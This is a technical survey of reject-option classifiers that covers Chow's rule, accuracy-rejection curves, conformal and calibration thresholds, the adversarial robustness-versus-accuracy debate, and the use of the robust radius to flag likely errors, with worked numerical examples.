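# Robustness-based and conformal methods for classifier abstention

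## Abstention, and the measures used to judge it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a medical image "benign" or "malignant". An ordinary classifier answers for every input, but one with a reject option can abstain and pass the case to a person, another system or further tests. Engineers have studied when a classifier should abstain since at least 1970, and the question has become more pressing as hospitals, banks and carmakers use classifiers for decisions where a single wrong answer can do serious harm.

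Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort images of skin lesions, and a dermatologist has time to look at only some of them. Even if the hospital knows the classifier is 95% accurate overall, it doesn't know which images the classifier gets wrong. It needs a second rule that refers an image to the dermatologist when the classifier is likely to be wrong about it. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a survey of such methods, describes the whole system as a pair (f, g). The predictor f predicts a class. The selection function g returns 1 or 0 for each input x, and the system outputs f(x) if g(x) = 1 and abstains otherwise. When f is a classifier, the pair is a selective classifier.

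In practice, g usually compares a score with a threshold. A common score is the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs that receive a prediction, and the selective accuracy is the accuracy on those inputs. If the hospital's system accepts 800 of 1,000 images and gets 776 of them right, its acceptance rate is 80% and its selective accuracy is 97%. A higher threshold lowers the acceptance rate and, if predictions with higher scores are more likely to be correct, raises the selective accuracy.

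### Chow's rule

How high should the threshold be? The classical answer bears the name of Chow, who set it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let a wrong prediction cost 1, a right one 0, and a referral d, with d between 0 and 1. Let p be the true probability, given the image, of the class that the classifier names. A prediction costs 1 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 1 − p. A referral costs d for certain. Prediction is therefore no dearer than referral when

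1 − p ≤ d, that is, when p ≥ 1 − d.

Naming the most probable class minimizes the expected loss, 1 − p, where p is the probability of the named class. If a referral has a loss of d = 0.2, the hospital accepts a prediction when the top class has a probability of at least 0.8. An image at 0.85 has an expected loss of 0.15, so it stays with the classifier. An image at 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.3, so referring it reduces the expected loss by 0.1. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so a hospital with d above 0.5 would never refer an image.

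Treating all errors as equally bad is unrealistic in medicine, where a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless biopsy. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) give the general rule in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*: compute the expected loss of naming each class, take the smallest, and abstain if it exceeds d. They also point out that d must be in the same units as the loss from an error, and it is not obvious how to weigh a missed tumour against half an hour of a doctor's time. A hospital can avoid this comparison by setting a maximum error rate for accepted cases and accepting as many as that allows, or by setting a minimum acceptance rate and making the error rate as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, differing only in how the threshold is found. The optimal system accepts inputs whose expected loss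 is below the threshold and rejects those above it, and it sometimes has to choose at random for inputs exactly on the threshold.

### True and estimated probabilities

All of this assumes that p is the true probability, which nobody has in practice. The classifier supplies an estimate, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that good estimates are especially hard to get from deep neural networks. Classification involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variability in the task itself. For example, two lesions may match in every feature the hospital records even though one is benign and the other malignant, so even a classifier with the exact probabilities would sometimes be wrong. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the difference between the distribution the classifier has learned and the distribution of the cases it is used on.

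Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, trace this difference to several sources. The training set may be too small or unrepresentative. The form of the model may be wrong, as with the naive Bayes classifier, which assumes the features are independent given the class. The distribution may also shift, for instance when a hospital uses a classifier trained on another hospital's patients. More training data helps with the first problem, but it helps with distribution shift only if some of it is labelled data from the hospital using the classifier.

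Without epistemic uncertainty, one minus the top estimated probability would equal the chance of an error, and Chow's rule would be sufficient. With it, the rule can make bad decisions. Suppose the classifier gives "benign" a probability of 0.9 for a group of images, but only 60% of them are benign. At d = 0.2 the hospital accepts all these predictions, and its average loss is 0.4 instead of the 0.2 it would incur by referring the images. It can't detect the mistake from the estimate alone. Detavernier and De Bock doubt that anyone can measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately, because the usual measures of aleatoric uncertainty rely on estimated probabilities that epistemic uncertainty has already distorted.

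*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that an error in an estimated probability changes the decision under Chow's rule only if it moves the probability across the threshold. At d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so estimating 0.96 when the true probability is 0.88 has no effect, but estimating 0.82 when it is 0.75 changes the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities are wrong, a single threshold no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, with supporting results on remote-sensing images.

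Ruggieri and Pugnana similarly distinguish two sorts of rejection. Ambiguity rejection withholds predictions near the boundary between classes, where aleatoric uncertainty is high. Novelty rejection withholds predictions for inputs unlike the training data. For example, one healthcare system in their survey abstains on patients younger than those in its training set. Robustness rules instead measure how much the input or the model can change before the prediction changes. Conformal rules use labelled cases from outside the training set to control how often a set of labels omits the true one. With either kind of rule, one still has to test whether it rejects the predictions that are wrong.

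### The accuracy-rejection curve

An abstention rule is usually tested on a set of cases with known labels. The test orders the predictions from least to most reliable according to the rule, rejects them one at a time in that order, and records the accuracy on the rest after each step. Plotting this accuracy against the share rejected gives the accuracy-rejection curve. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) summarises the curve by the area under it (AU-ARC), calculated as the average accuracy over all rejection rates.

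This example of the calculation uses ten invented predictions, seven right and three wrong. Both rankings start with the least reliable prediction. Ranking A puts the wrong ones first, third and sixth, and ranking B puts them first, second and tenth.

| Number rejected | Accuracy on the rest, ranking A | Accuracy on the rest, ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/10 = 0.700 | 7/10 = 0.700 |
| 1 | 7/9 = 0.778 | 7/9 = 0.778 |
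| 2 | 6/8 = 0.750 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| 3 | 6/7 = 0.857 | 6/7 = 0.857 |
| 4 | 5/6 = 0.833 | 5/6 = 0.833 |
| 5 | 4/5 = 0.800 | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| 6 | 4/4 = 1.000 | 3/4 = 0.750 |
| 7 | 3/3 = 1.000 | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| 8 | 2/2 = 1.000 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 9 | 1/1 = 1.000 | 0/1 = 0.000 |
| **Average (AU-ARC)** | **0.872** | **0.676** |

A perfect ranking would reject the three wrong predictions first, giving an area of 0.935. A random ranking has an expected area of 0.7, because accuracy stays at 0.7 on average however many predictions are rejected. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) describes the same pattern in real use, where uninformative scores give a nearly flat curve.

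Ranking B is worse than a random order when judged by area, but a hospital that can refer two images in ten should still prefer it to A, because at that point B gives an accuracy of 0.875 and A only 0.750. B's area is low because it ranks one wrong prediction as the most reliable of all, which sharply reduces accuracy once few predictions remain. Franc and colleagues explain this mismatch in their analysis of the closely related risk-coverage curve. The area is the expected performance when someone picks the acceptance rate uniformly at random, which few users do. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) calls such curves a coarse visual check that does not allow rigorous statistical comparison.

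The area also depends on the classifier's overall accuracy, not just on the ranking, and this is a bigger problem when reading published tables. Suppose a second classifier gets nine of the ten cases right and its predictions are ranked at random. Its expected area is 0.9, higher than the 0.872 of ranking A, even though a random ranking contains no information about which predictions are correct.

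The accuracy before any rejection, a, limits how much a ranking can add to the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. On a large test set, rejecting predictions in random order gives an area of a. A perfect ranking rejects all the wrong predictions first, so the accuracy after rejecting a share ρ is a/(1 − ρ) until ρ reaches 1 − a, and stays at 1 after that. The area under this curve is a − a ln a. A ranking can therefore add at most −a ln a over a random order, which is 0.25 for a classifier with 70% accuracy, 0.095 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%.

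Real results show both effects. Detavernier and De Bock applied one score, the estimated probability that the prediction is wrong, to two classifiers on a dataset of students' mathematics results. The area was 0.954 for a naive Bayes classifier and 0.777 for a generative forest, a probabilistic relative of the random forest. We cannot tell from these two areas how much of the gap comes from the order of the predictions and how much from the accuracy of the classifiers. On the same forest, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty reached 0.938. The predictions are identical and only their order differs, so the whole gain over 0.777 comes from the ranking. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) reports areas of 0.9968 and 0.9961 for two measures on a breast cancer dataset. Both are so close to 1 that the difference of 0.0007 is a poor reason to choose one measure over the other.

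One correction, used in Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), is to measure how far a curve lies below the best possible curve for the same base accuracy. In the invented example, ranking A falls 0.063 below its ceiling and the shuffled second classifier falls 0.09 below its own ceiling of 0.99, which puts the two in the right order. But the correction is incomplete, because a classifier with 99% accuracy cannot fall far short even when its cases are ranked at random. The safe comparison is between abstention rules applied to the same classifier and test cases.

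### From a ranking to a threshold

Even with a good ranking, the hospital must still choose a threshold for abstaining. Franc and colleagues separate the two tasks by defining a proper uncertainty score as any score that puts inputs in the same order as their true expected loss. Such a score is enough to build the optimal rule, whatever its values. Squaring every top-class probability leaves the order and the accuracy-rejection curve unchanged, but a threshold of 0.8 then selects different images. Conversely, a classifier that reports 0.7 for every image and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank one image above another. Rabanser likewise concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

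To accept 80% of images, the hospital can set its threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores on a separate set of images, which don't need labels. The set should be separate because scores on the training data may reflect overfitting, as Ruggieri and Pugnana warn. Limiting the error rate does require labels. In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich sorts labelled calibration cases by score and takes the lowest threshold above which the share of correct predictions meets the target. Because that share is an estimate, he adds an allowance for chance that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

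If the hospital fixes a threshold in advance and finds no error among 300 accepted calibration images, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If it tries ten thresholds and keeps the most convenient, the bound must allow for the search and rises to about 1.8%. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied such bounds to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of 2% while accepting almost 60% of the test images, counting an error only when the true label was not among the classifier's top five. The guarantee covers the average over accepted images, so an individual image may be far riskier. It also no longer applies if the images in use come from a different distribution than the calibration images.

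### Words and symbols with more than one meaning

Geifman and El-Yaniv call the acceptance rate "coverage", as do most papers on selective classification. In conformal prediction, coverage is instead the probability that a set of candidate labels contains the true one, as in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023). A method can have 95% coverage in this sense even if most of its sets contain several labels. Below, "acceptance rate" means the share of inputs that receive a prediction, and "conformal coverage" means the coverage of the label sets.

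The symbol ε has a different meaning in each of three papers. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), it is the maximum size of the change an attacker may make to an input. In Detavernier and De Bock's *Robustness quantification*, it is a weight in the mixture (1 − ε)p + εp\*, where p is the learned distribution and p\* an arbitrary one, so ε = 0.05 leaves 95% of the weight on p. In *How Nonconformity Functions and Difficulty of Datasets Impact the Efficiency* (2021), it is the rate at which conformal sets are allowed to miss the true label. "ε-robustness" can therefore mean that no input change up to size ε alters the prediction, or that no contamination of the model with weight ε does, and a prediction may well pass one test and fail the other.

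The alternative symbols also clash. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) uses δ for the size of a change to the model and r for the resulting robustness value. The paper on stratified robustness uses α for a fraction of the attacker's budget, while Franc and colleagues use it for a rejection threshold. From here on, r is the robust radius, the size of the smallest input change that alters the predicted class; ε is the weight of a contaminating distribution; and α is the error level of a conformal method.

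## Are more robust classifiers more accurate?

Robustness alone does not imply accuracy. A program that labels every skin image "benign" has an infinite robust radius for every prediction, because no change to an image can alter its answer. It is 80% accurate if 80% of the images show benign lesions and 30% accurate if only 30% do, but it is equally robust in both cases.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) deal with this case in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by distinguishing robustness from astuteness. A classifier is robust at an image if it gives the same answer for every image within a given distance, and astute if that answer is also correct. Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the classifier is astute, so the constant classifier gets only 80% or 30%.

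Robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on unchanged images, or clean accuracy, because the unchanged image is one of those the classifier has to get right. A robust accuracy of 75% thus guarantees a clean accuracy of at least 75%. It doesn't tell us which of two classifiers is more accurate, since one might have 90% clean and 50% robust accuracy and the other 80% and 60%. (Whether one classifier's sturdier predictions are more often right than its other predictions is a separate question.)

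High accuracy doesn't imply robustness. An early table in the paper on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers write this limit as ℓ∞ 8/255, where ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

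### The argument that accuracy and robustness conflict

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's loss, then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the changed image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unchanged images when the training set was small, especially for handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added data, and with the full training sets the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones.

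"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" constructs a simple classification problem to show that this loss of accuracy might be unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

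An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can push the weak features toward the wrong label, moving their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that relies on the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No combination of the features avoids this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the robust accuracy of any classifier on this problem is at most p/(1 − p) times its clean error rate. For p = 0.95, this factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

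The factor of 19 comes from pairs of inputs that the classifier can't tell apart. When an input's strong feature is right, the attack makes its weak features point to the wrong label. The input then looks just like an unattacked input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Inputs with a right strong feature are 19 times as common as inputs with a wrong one. For each additional unattacked input that the classifier gets right by relying on the weak features, it can therefore get 19 more attacked inputs wrong.

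### Replies to the argument

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objected that the attack in this problem does not produce proper adversarial examples, as that paper defines them. The numbers above show why one might agree. In a typical attacked input, the weak features favour the wrong label by odds of about 66 million to 1, while the strong feature favours the right one by 19 to 1. If the same input occurred without an attack, the best choice would be the label that the weak features favour.

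To see whether an attack of the usual size could make a real image look like a member of another class, Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets. They left out a few duplicated or very noisy images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 is about 0.031.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
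|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They then proved that gaps of this kind allow perfect accuracy and robustness together. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2m apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A photograph of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2m from everything else. After a change smaller than m, it is still less than m from the cats and more than m from everything else, so the classifier still answers "cat". For CIFAR-10's training images, m is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size. The proof doesn't apply to the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed, because its normal distributions overlap and leave no gap between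 the classes.

This answers the claim that the conflict is inevitable on such datasets, but it doesn't provide a way to train the classifier. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible cat picture, not just those in the training set. Yang and colleagues also accept that gaps between classes in a finite dataset don't establish perfect accuracy on new images. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.81% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the changed image, gave 84.46% clean and 48.58% robust accuracy.

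They attribute the remaining conflict between accuracy and robustness to poor generalisation. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.51% of attacked test images. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the clean accuracy of TRADES on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Better training can therefore improve both, although an ordinary network still had a higher clean accuracy of 95.85%.

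### Current models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. RobustBench had 98 models for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, with average clean accuracy of 87.49% and average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. These robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and a stronger attack might lower them.

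The ten most robust models on this leaderboard had an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, about six points above the average for all 98. This doesn't show that robustness made them more accurate, because the models also differ in size, training data and method. The top model uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and blocks small variations in its internal features around their average values. The paper presents this as a way to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy.

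Individual pairs of models often don't fit this pattern. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results as of March 2026, in which a 2023 model had 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy, while a 2021 model had 88.74% and 66.10%. The more robust model was therefore about five points less accurate on clean images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports two ImageNet models with clean accuracies of 75.3% and 75.0%. Their robust accuracies, measured on 1,000 images with attacks of at most 4/255, were 38.8% and 53.6%.

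Robust models are usually less accurate than comparable ordinary networks. Bunzel matched 96 of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and the robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate. For the 41 with an exact match, the gap was 7.92 points. Across all four leaderboards in the study, only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points. A hospital that switched from an ordinary network to a robust one should expect more errors on unattacked images, even though the most robust models are among the more accurate robust models.

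### Robust accuracy and the ranking of errors

A hospital that can refer images to a doctor also needs the classifier to be less certain about its wrong predictions than about its right ones. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested whether robust training preserves this ordering. They trained networks with six existing methods and one of their own, Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT). They used CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with two network designs and four ways of varying the training images, and trained each configuration three times. The networks then classified clean images, images altered by AutoAttack, and images with common defects such as noise and blur. None of the methods trains a network to reject attacked inputs.

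The study uses two measures of how well a classifier would support abstention. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It measures only the ranking, and a random ranking scores 50%. AUGRC starts from the share of all inputs that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong, and averages it over all acceptance rates. Lower values are better. If a is the accuracy before any rejection, then

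AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

With a perfect ranking, AUGRC equals the second term, so it depends on both ranking and accuracy, as the area under the accuracy-rejection curve does. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the larger network with the basic variation of training images, at ℓ∞ 8/255. AT is plain adversarial training, and AWP also perturbs the network's parameters during training. IKL-AT modifies the TRADES penalty, and TRADES-EMFF adds estimates of the evidence for each class. All values are percentages.

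| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.11 | 51.63 | 86.78 | 97.49 | 2.79 | 12.32 |
| AT-AWP | 85.28 | 53.57 | 85.07 | 96.56 | 2.96 | 11.64 |
| TRADES | 84.53 | 52.92 | 79.90 | 93.01 | 3.83 | 12.82 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89 | 55.85 | 81.03 | 93.88 | 3.58 | 11.26 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04 | 56.18 | 81.42 | 93.21 | 3.48 | 11.27 |
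| TRADES-EMFF | 84.97 | 50.35 | 80.09 | 93.19 | 3.67 | 14.03 |
| EV-AT | 88.16 | 55.38 | 85.68 | 96.98 | 2.20 | 10.70 |

The six existing methods have nearly the same clean accuracy, so the differences in their clean AUGRC come mostly from how well they rank their errors. Four of them have higher robust accuracy than AT, but all four rank their errors on clean images less well. IKL-AT's robust accuracy is 4.55 points higher than AT's, but its AUROC is 5.36 points lower. On images with common defects, the two methods are about equally accurate, but AUROC is 85.12% for AT and 79.42% for IKL-AT. A hospital that chose IKL-AT for its robust accuracy would refer more correct predictions to the doctor and let more wrong ones through than with AT.

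The choice is less clear on attacked images, where IKL-AT still ranks its errors worse than AT does but makes fewer of them and has a lower AUGRC. Averaged over clean and attacked images and all four ways of varying the training images, AT does slightly better, with an AUGRC of 7.85 against 8.00 for IKL-AT. The result reverses on CIFAR-100, where IKL-AT with basic variation has an average AUGRC of 17.52 against 19.27 for AT, because its gain in accuracy outweighs its slightly poorer ranking. We can't attribute IKL-AT's poorer ranking to its loss function alone, since its training also used parameter perturbation and a different learning-rate schedule.

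These differences matter at the error rates a user might demand. With AugMix, another way of varying the CIFAR-10 images, IKL-AT had a robust accuracy of 55.38%. A perfect ranking would let it accept about 58% of the attacked images with an error rate of 5%, but Sournac and colleagues found that it could accept only 23%. An attack that changes fewer labels can also harm abstention more. PGD-100, a single attack that takes 100 steps to increase the loss, leaves IKL-AT with a higher average accuracy than AutoAttack does, but when the training images had random patches removed, it raised IKL-AT's AUGRC on attacked images from 12.14 to 14.06.

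EV-AT is designed to make the uncertainty score itself resist attack. Its network gives each class a non-negative amount of evidence. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the class probabilities. With ten classes, 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the rest give "cat" a probability of 0.91, while no evidence at all gives every class 0.1. Training searches for the image change that most distorts the logarithms of these amounts (after adding 1) and penalises that distortion. The classifier abstains when its class probabilities are too evenly spread, as measured by their entropy.

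Averaged over all four ways of varying the images, EV-AT had the lowest AUGRC on CIFAR-10, at 6.52, compared with 7.68 for TRADES-AWP, the best existing method. EV-AT also had the highest average of clean and robust accuracy, at 71.84% against 70.29%. But its ranking was no better than that of plain adversarial training (AT). Averaging the published AUROC values over clean and attacked images gives about 90.3% for EV-AT and 90.9% for AT. EV-AT therefore has a lower AUGRC than AT because it makes fewer errors. Its advantage over IKL-AT, whose AUROC averages about 85.2%, comes from both fewer errors and better ranking.

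## Distance to the decision boundary as a sign of a correct prediction

The comparisons so far set one classifier against another. A hospital that has already chosen its classifier needs to know which of that classifier's predictions are right. One possible sign is how far an image lies from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. This distance is the robust radius:

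r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where δ is a change to the input x and ‖δ‖ is its size. Many image studies use the ℓ∞ size, and others use ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance. The true label does not appear in the definition, so the hospital can compute r for an image that nobody has diagnosed. If errors gather near the boundary, it can refer every image whose radius falls below a threshold.

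### The radius of a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and answers according to its sign. A change δ alters the score by w·δ, and to reach the boundary it has to cancel s(x) exactly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of ℓ2 size ‖δ‖ moves the score by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, and it moves it that far only if it points along w. The smallest sufficient change therefore has size

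r(x) = |s(x)| / ‖w‖.

For the score s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the input (4, 2) has a score of 10. The weight vector has length 5, so the radius is 10/5 = 2. Subtracting (1.2, 1.6), a change of length 2, gives (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 0. For ℓ∞, the score is divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so the radius is 10/7, or about 1.43. With more than two classes, each class i has its own weights wᵢ and score sᵢ. If the predicted class is i, the radius is the smallest value of (sᵢ − sⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ over the other classes j.

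### Why the radius and the top probability can disagree

For the two-class linear classifier, the radius adds no information beyond the usual probability. The logistic function turns the score s into a top probability of 1/(1 + e^(−|s|)). This probability and the radius both increase with |s|, so they rank any set of inputs in the same order.

A deep network's scores change faster around some inputs than around others. Suppose a two-class network gives image A's predicted class a lead of 4, and small changes to the image can reduce this lead by 100 per unit of distance. Image B has a lead of only 2, but changes can reduce it by only 20 per unit. If these rates hold all the way to the boundary, A has a top probability of 0.98 and a radius of 0.04, while B has 0.88 and 0.1. A hospital would refer B first if it ranked the images by probability, but A first if it ranked them by radius.

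In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured how often such disagreements occur in 32 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used an attack to estimate the radius of all 10,000 test images, then compared the ranking of images by radius with their ranking by the top score's lead over the second. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. Assuming no ties, the two measures ordered 64% of image pairs alike in the network with the lowest correlation and about 92% in the one with the highest. The correlation was at least 0.68 in 30 of the 32 networks, so the lead is usually a fair substitute for the radius in networks of this kind.

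Ngnawé and colleagues used the lead to find predictions that an attack could overturn. They warn against treating a small lead as a sign of error, because correctly classified and misclassified images can lie equally close to the boundary and so have equally small radii. They also doubt that radii are informative in ordinary networks, where an attack succeeds on practically every image.

### Computing the radius

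Computing the exact radius for a deep network takes a great deal of processing time. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves this problem hard for ReLU networks, which combine additions, multiplications by constants and the function max(0, x). Deciding whether some change within a given distance alters the answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Marro and Lombardi also ran an exact solver on about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nine small networks per dataset. The work, including a set of strong attacks for comparison, took about 45,000 core-hours. The solver did not find the exact radius for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

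An attack takes less computation than finding the exact distance r. It searches for an altered version of the image that the network assigns to a different class, and the distance to any such version is at least r. A faster set of attacks took Marro and Lombardi about eight hours on a single desktop machine and overestimated the exact distance by 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. Overestimating by the same percentage on every image would not change the ranking. But these networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and none classified more than 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the attacks may be less accurate on larger networks.

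The third option is a certified lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. An incomplete verifier computes a range guaranteed to contain every score the network could produce within a given distance of the image. If the predicted class scores highest throughout that range, the prediction is stable within that distance. If not, the result is inconclusive, since the range may include scores that no image within that distance would produce.

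These errors affect abstention in opposite directions. With a threshold of 0.01, the radius is too small if an attack finds a changed class at distance 0.008. If the attack fails, the radius could still be below 0.01, so the hospital may accept an unstable prediction. A lower bound of 0.012 guarantees that the radius is large enough, but when the bound is 0.008 the radius could still be above 0.01, and the hospital may refer a stable prediction.

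### Runtime verification on handwritten digits

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, proposed computing the radius of each input as it arrives and rejecting inputs with small radii. They trained a small MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons and 95.82% accuracy. They found the ℓ∞ radius by repeated halving with the verification program ERAN, which checks whether the prediction is stable at the middle of an interval, keeps the half that must contain the radius, and repeats.

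For a network of about 100 neurons, each exact check took 11 seconds on average. The search needs about eight checks, so it takes about a minute and a half per image. An incomplete check took less than a second. Some of the resulting lower bounds were zero, and the rest were between 44% and 100% of the exact radii.

Liu and colleagues then computed lower bounds for 34 networks, 31 for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. In every network, the average lower bound was larger for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. The averages below cover ten images of each kind.

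| Network | Accuracy | Average bound, right predictions | Average bound, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three hidden layers of 30 neurons | 95.82% | 0.0227 | 0.0056 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.62% | 0.0175 | 0.0064 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 73.66% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 |

For the convolutional MNIST network, they also reported how many predictions each threshold rejects, using 100 random images of each kind. The last two columns of the next table show these rejection rates applied to the full test set of 10,000 images, 138 of which the network misclassifies.

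| Threshold | Right predictions rejected | Wrong predictions rejected | Implied acceptance rate | Implied selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 48% | 99.3% | 99.28% |
| 0.008 | 1% | 69% | 98.1% | 99.56% |
| 0.010 | 4% | 80% | 95.0% | 99.71% |
| 0.012 | 7% | 90% | 91.9% | 99.85% |
| 0.014 | 16% | 95% | 82.9% | 99.92% |
| 0.016 | 28% | 100% | 71.0% | 100% |

The radius clearly helps identify errors here. At a threshold of 0.010, the rule catches four in five errors and issues a prediction for 95% of images. However, only 110 of the roughly 505 images it rejects would be errors, because correct predictions are so much more common than wrong ones. Catching the last few errors means rejecting far more correct predictions per error. Raising the threshold from 0.012 to 0.016 removes about 14 more wrong predictions and some 2,070 more correct ones.

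Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with the top probability, which might have done as well with almost no computation. They also could not say how close the bounds for the convolutional network were to its true radii, because the exact calculation had not finished after several days. A low bound may mean only that the verifier could not find a tight bound for that image.

On CIFAR-10 the evidence is weaker, because a difference in averages doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. Suppose nine right predictions have a radius of 0.0005 and a tenth has 0.0125, while every wrong prediction has 0.0009. The averages are 0.0017 and 0.0009, the same as in the CIFAR-10 network, but a threshold of 0.001 that rejects every wrong prediction would also reject nine of the ten right ones.

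### Accuracy at each distance

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) used an attack to estimate the ℓ2 radius of each test image, then sorted the images by radius and divided them into ten equal groups. Accuracy rose with the radius on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for ordinary networks with overall accuracies of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7% respectively. The doubt that Ngnawé and colleagues raise about ordinary networks therefore seems too strong. Even if an attack succeeds on nearly every image, the size of the perturbation it needs still helps to predict whether the original answer was right.

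The top probability also rose with the radius, but it was higher than the accuracy in every group. The gap was generally widest near the boundary, although the group closest to the boundary on ImageNet was an exception. The radius might therefore add useful information, because a hospital relying on the top probability alone would be most likely to overestimate its classifier's accuracy on images with small radii.

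Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, separated the effect of distance from that of confidence. They fitted a curve giving the usual attack distance at each level of confidence, then checked the images that fell furthest below it. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell cats from dogs after removing all black cats from the training set, and calibrated its probabilities on separate data. They then searched for errors among 2,000 "cat" predictions with a confidence above 65%. In the first 20 they checked, errors were about four times as common as the probabilities implied. A random search found errors at almost exactly the implied rate.

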